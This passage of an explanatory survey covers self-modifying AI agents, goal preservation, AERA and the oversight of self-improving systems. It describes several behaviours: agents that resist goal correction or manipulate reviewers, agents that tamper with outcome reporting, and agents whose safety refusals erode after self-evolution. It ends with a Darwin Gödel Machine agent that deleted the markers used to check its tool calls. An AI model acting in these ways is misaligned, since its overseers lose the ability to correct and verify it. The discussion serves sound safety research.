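| Hedonistic | 0.7 | 1.0 | Rewrites | Pursues only its own survival |
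| Ignorant | 0.7 | 0.7 | Either | Damages itself by accident |
| Realistic | 0.7 | 0.1 | Keeps | Resists correction |

The ignorant agent expects 0.7 either way because it does not foresee that the rewrite will change how it plays. The hedonistic agent does best by its own calculation if it rewrites the goal and then prevents anyone from changing it back. Everitt and colleagues warn that designers could accidentally build such an agent by having it maximise whatever its utility function returns at each moment.

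According to the paper's main theorem, if the realistic agent's first policy is optimal by its original utility function, every later policy it adopts will also act optimally by that function. Adopting a worse policy would itself be a bad choice by the original function, and an optimal agent makes no such choices. The theorem covers only situations the agent reaches, so a later policy might contain bad plans for situations that never come up.

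The agent can still change itself in harmless ways, such as rewriting its code to run faster. Its utility function does not have to penalise self-modification, which helps, because a penalty that spared all the useful changes would be hard to write.

### What a protected goal leaves exposed

Under the theorem, the agent keeps whatever goal it starts with, even a mistaken one. Suppose the designers of the draughts program rewarded captures when they meant to reward wins, and now want to correct the mistake. By the capture goal, the program expects 0.7 if it stays as it is and 0.1 if they correct it. These are the same numbers as before, so a realistic agent will refuse the correction for the same reason it refused to make its goal trivial. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it accepts such corrections.

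A realistic agent may also have reason to give up part of its ability to learn. Suppose the draughts program tries an unfamiliar opening in one game out of 20. It estimates that its usual opening wins 60% of the time and unfamiliar ones 50%. If it stopped experimenting, its expected win rate would rise from 59.5% to 60%. But if one of the unfamiliar openings would win 70% of the time, the program would never learn this. A good planner would give some weight to what it might learn, but Everitt and colleagues note that even an agent that plans optimally given its beliefs may explore too little.

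Similarly, designers might want an agent to learn its goal gradually from people. A realistic agent would want to stop this learning, because pursuing any later version of the goal looks like a loss when judged by the current version.

The theorem also doesn't cover tampering with information. The program might leave its utility function unchanged but alter the software that reports who won.

### How small errors can grow

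Everitt and colleagues assumed that the agent always picks the best option. Jakub Tětek and colleagues dropped that assumption in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*. Their agent's choices can fall short of the best expected utility by up to a small amount $\epsilon$.

The trouble comes from discounting. When the agent makes its first choice, it counts a loss at step $t$ at only $\gamma^{t-1}$ times its full size. It may therefore adopt a successor that will behave terribly much later, because the mistake looks tiny in advance. By step $t$, the expected loss of future utility can be as large as

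$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

The second term is the most utility that the agent could get from that point on. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that maximum is 10, and the possible loss grows like this:

| Step | Possible loss | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1% |
| 23 | 1.0 | 10% |
| 45 | 10 | 100% |

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the maximum is 100, and the same initial error takes about 690 steps to reach it. An agent that cannot modify itself and whose choices are always within $\epsilon$ of the best never loses more than $\epsilon$ from any point on. A self-modifying agent can lose more, because it can pass control to a successor that makes larger errors than it does.

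By contrast, the loss from errors of knowledge stays bounded however long the agent keeps changing itself. If an agent chooses perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to $\epsilon$ at each step, it loses at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, that is 0.2 out of a possible 10. The agent only adopts successors at least as good by its own slightly mistaken standard, so self-modification adds no further error. Tětek and colleagues prove similar results for agents with slightly wrong beliefs about the world and for agents that discount the future too heavily.

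Being aware of its own mistakes may not make an agent more careful. Tětek and colleagues point out that the agent's reasoning about its mistakes would be subject to the same errors.

These are worst cases, and most agents with small errors would probably do much better. The growing loss matters only to someone who cares about the distant future more than the agent does. Designers often do, since they use discounting to make planning manageable without believing that later results matter less. Real systems choose imperfectly, so the theorem about perfectly rational agents offers little reassurance about them.

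### How self-change can outrun the evidence

An agent can keep its goal and still lose its ability to learn. Wang and colleagues describe one cause, the utility-learning tension. A change may raise an agent's utility on the evidence it has so far while weakening the conditions that let it learn from evidence. They prove that an agent avoids this only if the combined set of rules it can reach through its own edits has bounded capacity.

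The limit on capacity must cover all the versions the program can reach, taken together. Suppose every version of the draughts program uses a single fixed rule to sort positions into won and lost. Each version has zero capacity, since one fixed rule cannot adapt to data. But if the program can rewrite itself to use any other rule, the versions together include every possible rule, and their combined capacity is enormous.

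Greater capacity requires more data. Suppose some rule in a family of capacity $d$ is exactly right. To have a probability of at least $1-\delta$ of finding a rule with an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$, a learner needs roughly

$$m \approx \frac{d\,\ln(1/\varepsilon) + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

examples, ignoring constants. For an error rate of 10% and a probability of 95%, a capacity of 10 requires about 260 examples, and a capacity of 1,000 requires about 23,000. Only about 30 of these come from the term for $\delta$, so the requirement grows almost in proportion to capacity.

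If no rule in the family is exactly right, the $\sqrt{K/m}$ bound given earlier applies instead, and the number of examples needed rises to about 1,000 and 100,000.

Only some edits enlarge the family of rules the learner can represent. According to Wang and colleagues, a new update rule or a new procedure for selecting changes mostly affects which of the available rules the learner reaches. A new architecture is riskier because it can let the learner represent more rules.

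The shortage is worst for human corrections. Correcting 500 of the draughts program's judgments would provide more than the 260 examples required at the lower capacity, but far fewer than the 23,000 required at the higher one. According to *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, a system given too few corrections may treat each one as a special case and behave as before in all other cases.

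An agent can also become harder to correct without any increase in capacity. Suppose it starts by learning equally from game results and human corrections. If corrections tend to lower its score, it may gradually reduce the weight it gives them to almost nothing. It would keep getting better at the game, and its update procedure would still run after every correction, but the corrections would hardly change it.

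The position paper tests part of this idea in a small synthetic experiment. One learner stopped training at a fixed limit and another trained well past it. The same corrections then improved performance on new cases by $0.0050 \pm 0.0039$ in the first learner and $0.0044 \pm 0.0033$ in the second. The difference is much smaller than the spread, so this is weak evidence.

Better evidence comes from ordinary neural networks, which can lose their ability to learn when they train on one task after another. Resetting some of a network's units is one way to prevent this. A self-changing learner could have the same weakness and might also remove the procedure that prevents it, especially if resetting units temporarily lowers its score.

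### What happened to safety in self-changing agents

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured how the safety of language-model agents changed as the agents modified themselves. They call unintended harmful results of this process "misevolution". They examined changes to a model's weights and to an agent's memory, tools and workflow, and found problems in all four.

In the memory experiment, a coding agent worked on the software bugs in SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and wrote summaries of strategies that had helped. The researchers then added these summaries to its instructions and asked it to write harmful code.

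| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Requests the agent refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Successful attacks | 0.6% | 20.6% |

The weights of the model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, did not change. The refusal rate fell by 45 percentage points, while successful attacks rose by only 20, so many of the requests that the agent stopped refusing still did not lead to a successful attack.

A second memory experiment tested whether agents would learn misleading lessons from their past successes. The researchers wrote 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a record of earlier actions and the feedback on them. In one medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing, because reassurance had received good feedback before. In more than 60% of cases, leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, chose actions that resembled past successes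 but harmed the user or the business. Since the researchers wrote the histories themselves, the results show that such failures can happen, but not how often they would happen in normal use.

To study changes to weights, Shao and colleagues tested models that had trained on tasks the models themselves had invented. All of them became less safe, and safety declined gradually in two that the researchers followed for 200 training steps. Another agent, which used a computer and chose its own training tasks, refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites before training. Afterward, it followed such instructions and no longer avoided the websites.

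This experiment doesn't show that self-generated training is worse than training chosen by people. Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety, and some of the models tested started from base versions without the usual safety training.

Agents built on leading models also handled tools poorly. They created and reused tools with possible security flaws in over 76% of cases, and failed to reject malicious external tools nearly 93% of the time. These figures alone do not show that the agents got worse over time.

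None of these agents deliberately rewrote its goal. They kept changes that helped with their tasks, and refusing to write harmful code contributed nothing to those tasks. They resemble Everitt's ignorant agent in this way, which changes itself without predicting how it will behave afterwards. Omohundro's argument gives little assurance in such a case, because the agent does not compare its future behaviour with everything its designers wanted.

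Self-modification does not always make behaviour worse. In the 2026 experiments with AIDE², the rewritten research agent cheated less often than the agent it started from. The effect probably depends heavily on what the evaluator measures. Designers could add a fixed set of safety tests and reject any version that did worse on them, though an agent could still become less safe in ways the tests did not cover. Shao and colleagues describe their remedies as preliminary.

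### The protected core and its dilemma

Thórisson's answer to unpredictable self-change is a protected core, a part of the system that its own learning is not allowed to change. He argued in 2017 that nature has something similar, because an animal's basic control mechanisms must stay stable enough for the species to survive, even if the individual does not. In an engineered system, the core lets designers guarantee predictable behavior at some level of abstraction throughout the system's life. For example, the designers of the draughts program might not be able to predict its moves but would still know that it will always try to win by legal play.

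Thórisson also assumes that designers supply a system's top-level goals, which he calls drives. The system can still revise or abandon the goals it sets itself, so a core could be quite small and leave most of the system's goals open to change.

But a system cannot improve anything in a fixed core, and if the core can change, the designers lose any guarantee that depended on it. Suppose the core limits the program's capacity to 100. The earlier rule of thumb puts the margin of error at roughly $\sqrt{K/m}$ for capacity $K$ and $m$ examples, so this limit suits a margin of 0.1 with 10,000 examples. With a million examples, the same margin would allow a capacity of 10,000, and the old limit would hold the program back. If the program could set its own limit, it might raise it much too early, because a larger family of rules can nearly always fit past games better.

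Designers can avoid this problem by protecting a rule for setting the limit instead of a fixed number. Wang and colleagues let the limit depend on the amount of data. The core might allow one unit of capacity for every 100 examples, so that the limit rises as the program plays more games. This works only if the designers know in advance how the limit should change, because the program can't correct a wrong rule.

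Perrier argues that some part must stay fixed during any act of self-modification, because otherwise there is no definite object whose changes can be tracked. The fixed part can differ from one act to the next. For example, the program could keep its scoring formula fixed while it edits its credit rule, and then do the reverse, so it might seem not to need a permanent core.

The difficulty comes when an update also changes the test by which the system recognises itself. In Perrier's formal model, $U$ is the update and $D$ is the operator that distinguishes the system's parts. The distinctions survive the update if the order of the two operations makes no difference:

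$$UD = DU$$

If the order does matter, any description the system builds from $D$ will usually change too. Suppose the draughts program checks its goal by scoring 100 stored games and comparing the results with recorded scores. If an update rewrites both the goal and the recorded scores, the check will still pass. The program might still play well, but passing the check would be no evidence that its goal was unchanged.

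### Changing the core under a stricter test

A core could allow changes but hold them to a higher standard than changes to the rest of the system, much as many countries make it harder to amend a constitution than to pass a law. Proof would be the strictest standard, but an agent cannot in general prove that a successor with the same axioms is trustworthy.

Osmani proposes a less demanding test for changes to the evaluator. The designers first fix a set of conditions $\Phi$ that every evaluator must meet. When the system proposes a new evaluator $\tilde\ell$, a checking procedure replaces it with the closest one that meets the conditions:

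$$\ell_{\text{new}} = \arg\min_{\ell \in K_\Phi} D(\ell, \tilde\ell)$$

Here $D$ measures how different two evaluators are, and $K_\Phi$ contains the evaluators that pass the conditions on a set of audited cases.

Suppose the draughts program scores a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and proposes to add a bonus of up to 0.7 for captures. A loss with many captures could then score higher than a draw with none. If $\Phi$ requires that a better result always score higher, the procedure would have to reduce the maximum bonus to just under 0.5, which would still let the program use captures as a sign of progress.

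This makes the core smaller without removing it, because $\Phi$ and the checking procedure stay fixed. The guarantee also covers only the audited cases, so an evaluator that passes the audit might still violate the conditions in some unusual position that nobody included. Osmani's proposal is theoretical, so there is no evidence yet of how often this would happen.

### Changing the core with outside approval

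Alternatively, the system can propose changes to its core and someone outside it can decide whether to accept them. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* suggests several ways to stop an agent from rewriting the gate that checks its changes, including human approval, separate monitoring software and limits built into the hardware. It acknowledges that each has weaknesses.

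Human reviewers may miss a fault in a long and complicated change. An agent may also find it easier to influence the reviewers than to improve its proposal. Tětek and colleagues count manipulating an operator as an indirect form of self-modification, and a realistic agent would have a reason to do this whenever reviewers were about to change its goal. Outside approval also conflicts with part of Thórisson's plan, since he wanted self-developing systems to be free from direct outside reprogramming.

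Reviewers need to know whether a proposed version can still learn from correction, and tests of its present behaviour do not show this. The position paper proposes a minimum standard of correctability. For the draughts program, reviewers could correct 100 of each version's misjudgements and measure its improvement on 1,000 similar positions it has not seen. If the present version improves by five percentage points and the proposed version by only one, they should reject the change, even if the proposed version currently wins more games.

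The paper also suggests reserving part of the system's capacity for human corrections, so that ordinary learning cannot use it up. This would probably reduce performance somewhat. Nobody has yet tested either proposal on a large self-modifying system.

A reviewer could also undo bad changes, as the success-story algorithm does automatically, but only after recognizing that they were bad. A system that has damaged its own evaluator may not be able to tell which changes to reverse, so the reviewer needs separate records and an evaluator that the system cannot edit.

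How much harm a protected core does depends on whether its contents are right. A fixed goal of winning does a draughts program no harm, because its designers know exactly what they want. When a system has broader tasks, its designers may be unable to state the goal correctly at the start, and protecting their first attempt would preserve any mistakes in it.

The position paper instead suggests protecting the system's uncertainty about what people want. The system could then revise its view of the goal as people corrected it, but could not decide that it no longer needed correction. This would let the designers who mistakenly rewarded captures repair the goal later. The core would still have to specify whose corrections count.

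## What self-application does and does not give by way of autonomy

If the designers of a draughts program protect its goal of winning, the program could still rewrite its search, its scoring formula and its credit rule without anyone's approval. Whether that makes it autonomous depends on how autonomy is defined. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo point out in *Autonomy* (2007) that researchers in artificial life have no agreed definition, which makes progress hard to measure.

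### Four meanings of autonomy

In the weakest sense, a system is autonomous if it acts without supervision, as a robot vacuum cleaner does when it cleans the flat while its owner is out.

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* uses a stricter meaning, by which an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of its own experience. One of their examples is a dung beetle that plugs its nest with a ball of dung. If someone takes the ball away on the journey, the beetle still goes through the motions of plugging the nest. Nobody supervises the beetle, but it cannot correct its built-in assumption that it still has the ball. A draughts program that starts with only the rules and learns the rest from its own games is much more autonomous by this measure.

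A third meaning comes from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who described living things as systems that produce and maintain their own organisation. A cell, for example, makes the enzymes and membrane that keep it going. Froese and colleagues call this constitutive autonomy, and contrast it with behavioural autonomy, which concerns only what a system does. People who study behavioural autonomy tend to play down the difference between artificial and biological agents, while those who study constitutive autonomy tend to treat it as absolute.

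Finally, an autonomous system might choose its own final goals, which it pursues for their own sake. This is closest to what moral philosophers mean by autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes personal autonomy as living by reasons and motives that one takes as one's own and that are not the product of manipulation.

A system can have one kind of autonomy without the others. A bacterium maintains its own organisation, but it learns very little and did not choose its goal. The draughts program learns nearly everything it knows, but it did not choose its goal either, and a programmer has to maintain its code.

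### Programs that produce programs

In 2009 Nivel and Thórisson tried to work out how an engineer could build a system that is autonomous in the biological sense. They complained that a Mars rover would ignore an alien waving its tentacles in front of the cameras. People on Earth would probably notice the alien, and engineers would then have to upload new software. Nivel and Thórisson wanted a rover that could generate the new mission, and the skills for it, by itself.

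Nivel and Thórisson define autonomy as self-programming, which they divide into two parts. The first is operational closure, meaning that the system's programs produce its programs. Varela had described a network of processes that continually regenerates the components that carry them out. In their version, programs replace the components and running programs replace the processes. Planning then means writing a program that carries out the plan, and learning means modifying existing programs to work better.

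Operational closure alone would not be very useful. A draughts program might endlessly write routines that write other routines without ever playing better. The definition therefore also requires semantic closure, meaning that the system observes this production and steers it towards its goals. This requires models of what its programs do, what resources they use and when they are appropriate. The draughts program might find that it loses endgames because one routine takes too long, and write a faster one. The system also produces these models itself, so its steering can improve too.

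The analogy with living things does not extend to purpose. An organism maintains itself to survive, but as Nivel and Thórisson note, death is no threat to a computer. They replace survival with success in a mission, which somebody has to supply. They envision a machine that rebuilds even its motivations, but the internal drives were among the parts they kept fixed in the system they had built.

That system, Loki, ran the stage machinery for a play in Paris in 2005. It consisted of about 300,000 small pieces of code and data, and it adjusted to the actors and to changes in the script over a total of 20 days. Nivel and Thórisson took this as evidence that the approach could work in real time, though the production did not allow a formal evaluation.

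### Auto-catalytic, endogenous and reflective systems

Four years later, Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues (2013), in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, restated the definition as three requirements:

- **Auto-catalytic:** the system's components create and replace one another as it runs. The term comes from chemistry, where each member of an auto-catalytic set can form with the help of other members.
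- **Endogenous:** the system's behaviour results only from its own operation and goals. Nobody can control it directly. An operator can give it instructions, but it weighs them against what it already knows, as a person would.
- **Reflective:** the system can analyse and rewrite its own structure, because it has a description of that structure in a form it can use.

Auto-catalysis is another name for operational closure, and reflection makes semantic closure possible. The requirement to be endogenous makes explicit that the system is independent of its operators.

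Thórisson (2021), in *The 'Explanation Hypothesis' in General Self-Supervised Learning*, measures full autonomy from the moment a system starts work in its environment. Anything its designers did earlier, including writing its goals, doesn't count against it, so the system can still be called endogenous. Russell and Norvig's measure would count that earlier work, because it depends on how far the agent still relies on what its designers knew. A system could therefore be fully autonomous by Thórisson's measure but only partly autonomous by Russell and Norvig's.

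Nivel and colleagues speak of "bounded autonomy", limited by the mission and by finite time, memory and knowledge. They also place the management of motivations in a protected core that the system cannot rewrite, because it might otherwise escape its designers' constraints.

### How AERA learns from experience

Nivel and colleagues built AERA (Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture) to meet these requirements. It has a fixed part, the executive, and a memory that changes constantly. The memory starts with a seed containing the drives, a few hand-written models and some basic commands.

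A drive can be as general as "keep operating successfully". The system can't observe this directly, so the designers also write models that connect it to something observable, such as a reward from the system's owner.

Most of what AERA learns takes the form of small models in which one kind of event leads to another. The executive can run each model in both directions. For example, a model might represent that moving a hand that holds a cube also moves the cube. If the system observes the hand moving, it can use the model to predict where the cube will go. If its goal is to have the cube somewhere else, it can use the same model to derive the sub-goal of moving the hand.

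AERA builds new models when something surprises it, either because a prediction fails or because it reaches a goal in a way it did not predict. It searches its recent inputs for events that came before the surprise and builds a model from each plausible candidate. Many of these guesses will be wrong, since an event can come first without being the cause. The executive therefore keeps score:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{e^+}{e+1}$$

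Here $e$ is the number of predictions the model has made and $e^+$ is the number that came true. A model whose only prediction came true gets 0.5, one that has been right 9 times out of 10 gets 0.82, and one that has been right 90 times out of 100 gets 0.89. A new model therefore gains influence only as its predictions come true. If its reliability falls below a threshold, the executive stops other models from using its predictions but keeps checking them, so the model can recover. The executive deletes the model if its reliability falls below a second, lower threshold.

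When a prediction passes through several models, the executive multiplies the models' reliabilities, so three models at 0.9 give a prediction with a likelihood of about 0.73. The system never has time to follow up on everything, so it prioritizes urgent goals and conclusions that rest on reliable models.

Models also become more general with experience. Suppose the system's goal is to reach Reykjavik University, and it has seen two yellow number 19 buses with different licence plates go there. It forms a rule that covers yellow number 19 buses with any plate. It then sees that a yellow 14 and a yellow 15 do not go there, so it adds a rule that yellow buses in general do not, with an exception for the 19. Rules that mention particular plates fall out of use and eventually disappear.

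Nivel and colleagues argue that such a system needs no proof that its changes are improvements and no protection against destructive ones. It makes only small additions and removals, and a bad addition loses its influence after a few failures. This argument is reasonable for the models, but it does not carry over to the drives, which the designers did protect against destructive changes. They also concede that the system's rewrites would be useless in a sufficiently deceptive environment.

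### Learning to conduct an interview

To test AERA, the researchers had a prototype watch two people talk and then take the place of either one. The people sat in separate rooms and saw each other as avatars on a screen, with a table of objects between them. The prototype received a stream of data from sensors that tracked their heads and arms, and from software that recognised their words and the pitch of their voices.

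In the first experiment, one person told the other to pick up coloured cubes and spheres and put them somewhere else. The seed contained commands for moving a hand, grasping, releasing and pointing, and models of their effects. In the second experiment, an interviewer asked about recycling objects such as a glass bottle and a newspaper. The researchers gave the prototype no grammar for these conversations. Its top-level goals included pleasing the interviewer, which they defined as getting the interviewer to say "thank you" or ask a new question.

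| | Moving objects | Recycling interview |
|---|---|---|
| Language | A few sentence patterns | 100 words, freely combined |
| Observation time | About 2.5 minutes | About 20 hours |
| Turns observed | About 17 | About 8,000 |
| Errors afterwards | 0 | 0 |

The interview required nearly 500 times as much observation, which Nivel and colleagues put down to the greater variety of sentences.

In the first experiment, the prototype learned to look at pointing gestures to find out what "there" meant, and to use "it" for an object just mentioned. It also learned that an interviewer who wants an object moved can ask the other person to move it. In the second experiment, the researchers set a time limit on the interview, and the prototype observed the interviewer interrupting as the limit approached. When the prototype later took the interviewer's role, the person it was questioning deliberately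 gave long answers early on, which it had not seen before. It predicted that the interview would overrun, and it interrupted.

Zero errors after 20 hours is striking, but the test conditions were quite favourable. The two people in the first experiment were developers of the system, and in the second the prototype talked to one of the people it had watched. The researchers looked for mistakes in their own recordings, which lasted some tens of minutes for each role. They also limited the speech recogniser's output to the 100 permitted words, because the recogniser made too many mistakes otherwise. A statistical analysis of the timing found similar patterns of turn-taking with and without the machine, though the machine's behaviour was somewhat simpler. Nivel and colleagues expect the skills to work with other people, but did not test this or run another learning system on the same data for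 comparison.

How much the prototype learned alone is also debatable. Thórisson's 2021 paper defines a teacher as any outside aid meant to improve a particular agent's learning. Two people who spend 20 hours demonstrating an interview to a machine arguably fit that definition, even if they never correct it.

### Did AERA change how it learns?

The prototype changed its knowledge but not its learning mechanism. The procedures that search for causes, score and generalise models, and delete the bad ones belong to the executive, which is fixed. When a model relates quantities, for example, the executive tries a short list of templates for linear relationships. If a different kind of relationship had suited the task better, the prototype could have approximated it with several linear steps, but it could not have added a template.

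What AERA has learned influences what it learns next. When it searches for the cause of a surprise, it favours inputs that its useful models already handle. Better models should therefore direct its search towards better candidates, which may help it learn faster. This is presumably why Nivel and colleagues speak of recursive self-improvement. But they don't report measuring whether the prototype learned faster over time. They could have tested this by giving it a second interview on another subject and seeing whether it needed fewer than 20 hours.

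The architecture goes further by letting a system monitor and adjust its own executive. The executive records its activity, such as which models ran and which jobs missed their deadlines, and feeds these records back as inputs. It also makes some of its settings available as commands. A system could learn that its jobs are missing deadlines and raise the reliability threshold, which would leave fewer models competing for time. That would be a clear case of self-application, although it would adjust the settings of fixed procedures without replacing them. Nivel and colleagues report that this facility worked, but the interview prototype did not use it.

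The AERA prototype reached the levels of self-programming at which a system writes new programs and builds larger structures from them, but it did not change the principles by which it did so. AERA is therefore closer to Varela's idea of a system that maintains its own organisation than to a learner that redesigns how it learns.

Nivel and colleagues listed several problems still to solve. Their system learned only from surprises, so it had no curiosity and could not design experiments, and it was poor at finding hidden causes. They also said it was too early to claim the approach would scale. In later theoretical work from the group, *Seed-Programmed Autonomous General Learning* (Thórisson, 2020) proposes that a system with the right seed could learn about any phenomenon, as long as the seed refers to things the system can observe from the start and each new phenomenon has something in common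 with what the system already knows. A year later, Thórisson wrote that machines capable of this kind of learning were still mostly at the theoretical or blueprint stage.

### Models that help to build their successors

The nearest present case, on a much larger scale, is at Anthropic, where the model Claude now writes most of the company's code, presumably including code for work on its own successors. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives the share as 80%, and The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* gives it as more than 90%. Both articles cover a paper Anthropic published in June 2026.

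Both figures come from the company itself, and the gap between them is a reason to treat them as approximate. They are decent evidence that the model now makes many small decisions that programmers used to make. But the model's share of the code is poor evidence of who decides what the code is for.

A model that helps to train its successor is not quite an example of self-application, because the model itself doesn't change. The same is true of the parent agent in Alexander's environment, which earns rewards by writing a child. If we count the whole company as the system, it does improve its own way of working, but the system then includes the people who choose the projects and judge the results.

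Anthropic's paper describes three possible futures. In one, progress stalls, and in another, AI systems completely take over their own improvement. According to The Decoder, Anthropic places itself on a path between these two, where efficiency keeps rising but people still control the direction.

Keeping that control may get harder even if nobody decides to give it up. The Next Web reports that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Anthropic attributes this to Amdahl's law, by which speeding up one step of a process leaves the next slowest step as the limit. If writing code takes four fifths of a project's time and reviewing it takes one fifth, even instant coding makes the project at most five times faster. Any further gain has to come from faster review. The obvious ways to speed up review are to do it less carefully or to have a model do it, and both take part of the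 evaluation away from people.

### More say over means

In each of these cases, a system decides more about how to reach a goal than its designers did in advance. Nobody wrote a rule telling AERA's prototype to interrupt a slow speaker. A model that writes most of a company's code presumably settles many details that programmers would once have settled. Self-application extends this to how the system learns. A system that can rewrite its credit rule decides how it learns to win a game as well as how it plays.

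None of this requires the system to choose its final goals. AERA's prototype could find new ways to get a "thank you", but it had no way to drop that goal. Likewise, Claude can write a program without deciding that the program is worth having.

The distinction between means and goals is less clear in practice, because a designer's statement of a goal usually leaves something out. The prototype's designers wanted it to please the interviewer and used "thank you" as the sign of success. It had only a few gestures and 100 words, so it had little opportunity to get thanked without being helpful. A system with many more means might find that flattery or nagging works just as well. It would still be pursuing its original goal, but in ways its designers didn't want. The exact wording of a goal therefore matters more when a system has more means to choose from.

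### Does full autonomy require the evaluator too?

Someone could object that a system which improves itself by another's standard is not autonomous, even if it freely chooses its means. Kant held a similar view about people. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, he thought an autonomous will must be able to give itself its own law, independently of outside influence. By that criterion, AERA's prototype seems resourceful but not autonomous, because others set the standard by which it improves.

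A practical argument also supports the objection. The evaluator determines which versions survive, so whoever sets it largely determines what the system becomes, without having to intervene again.

A system could have its own evaluator in several senses, with very different consequences. First, it might only run the evaluator itself. AERA already does this for its models. Its executive compares each prediction with what happens and adjusts the score, without a person checking the results. A draughts program can likewise check whether a move loses a piece. Such a system depends less on people for its knowledge, but its goals do not change.

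A learner applied to itself might also be able to revise its evaluator. The coding agents that rewrite themselves have mostly had fixed evaluators, but this isn't technically necessary. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang mention the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which evaluators and agents evolve together. The process runs in separate periods, which keeps the standard steady enough for the agents to improve against it.

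A system that revises its evaluator still needs some basis for preferring the new one. Suppose the draughts program considers replacing "win" with "win in as few moves as possible". If its designers gave it a rule for comparing evaluators, the choice still depends on their standard. If it has no basis for comparing them, its choice is arbitrary, and an arbitrary change of goal hardly makes it more autonomous. If it uses its present evaluator to decide, it will usually keep that evaluator, as Everitt's realistic agent keeps its utility function.

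The most demanding requirement is that the standard originate with the system. People probably don't meet this requirement. They are born with hunger and fear, get their first values from their families, and reject some of those values based on others. A Kantian would answer that moral law comes from reason, not from appetite or upbringing. If that is right, a machine would need reason in Kant's sense, which the ability to edit its own evaluator would not provide.

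The account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is easier to satisfy, because a motive can come from elsewhere and still be one's own. A person who grew up in a family of doctors may become a doctor autonomously if she has thought about it and could have decided otherwise. AERA doesn't satisfy this account either, because it cannot consider whether its drives are good and its architecture prevents it from giving them up. A system that could do both would have a better claim to choosing its goals, but its designers would be less sure what it would do.

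The objection is right that self-application does not give a system final goals of its own, and access to the evaluator would not be enough to do so either. But a system doesn't need its own final goals to have the other kinds of autonomy. It can work unsupervised, correct its designers' mistakes about the world, and maintain its own programs while pursuing a goal that someone else chose.

Whether the goal and the evaluator stay outside the system's control depends on how the system is built. A learning mechanism that applies to the whole cognitive system will apply to them too unless something prevents it, and an instruction may not be enough. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent deleted the markers used to check its tool calls despite instructions to leave them alone.
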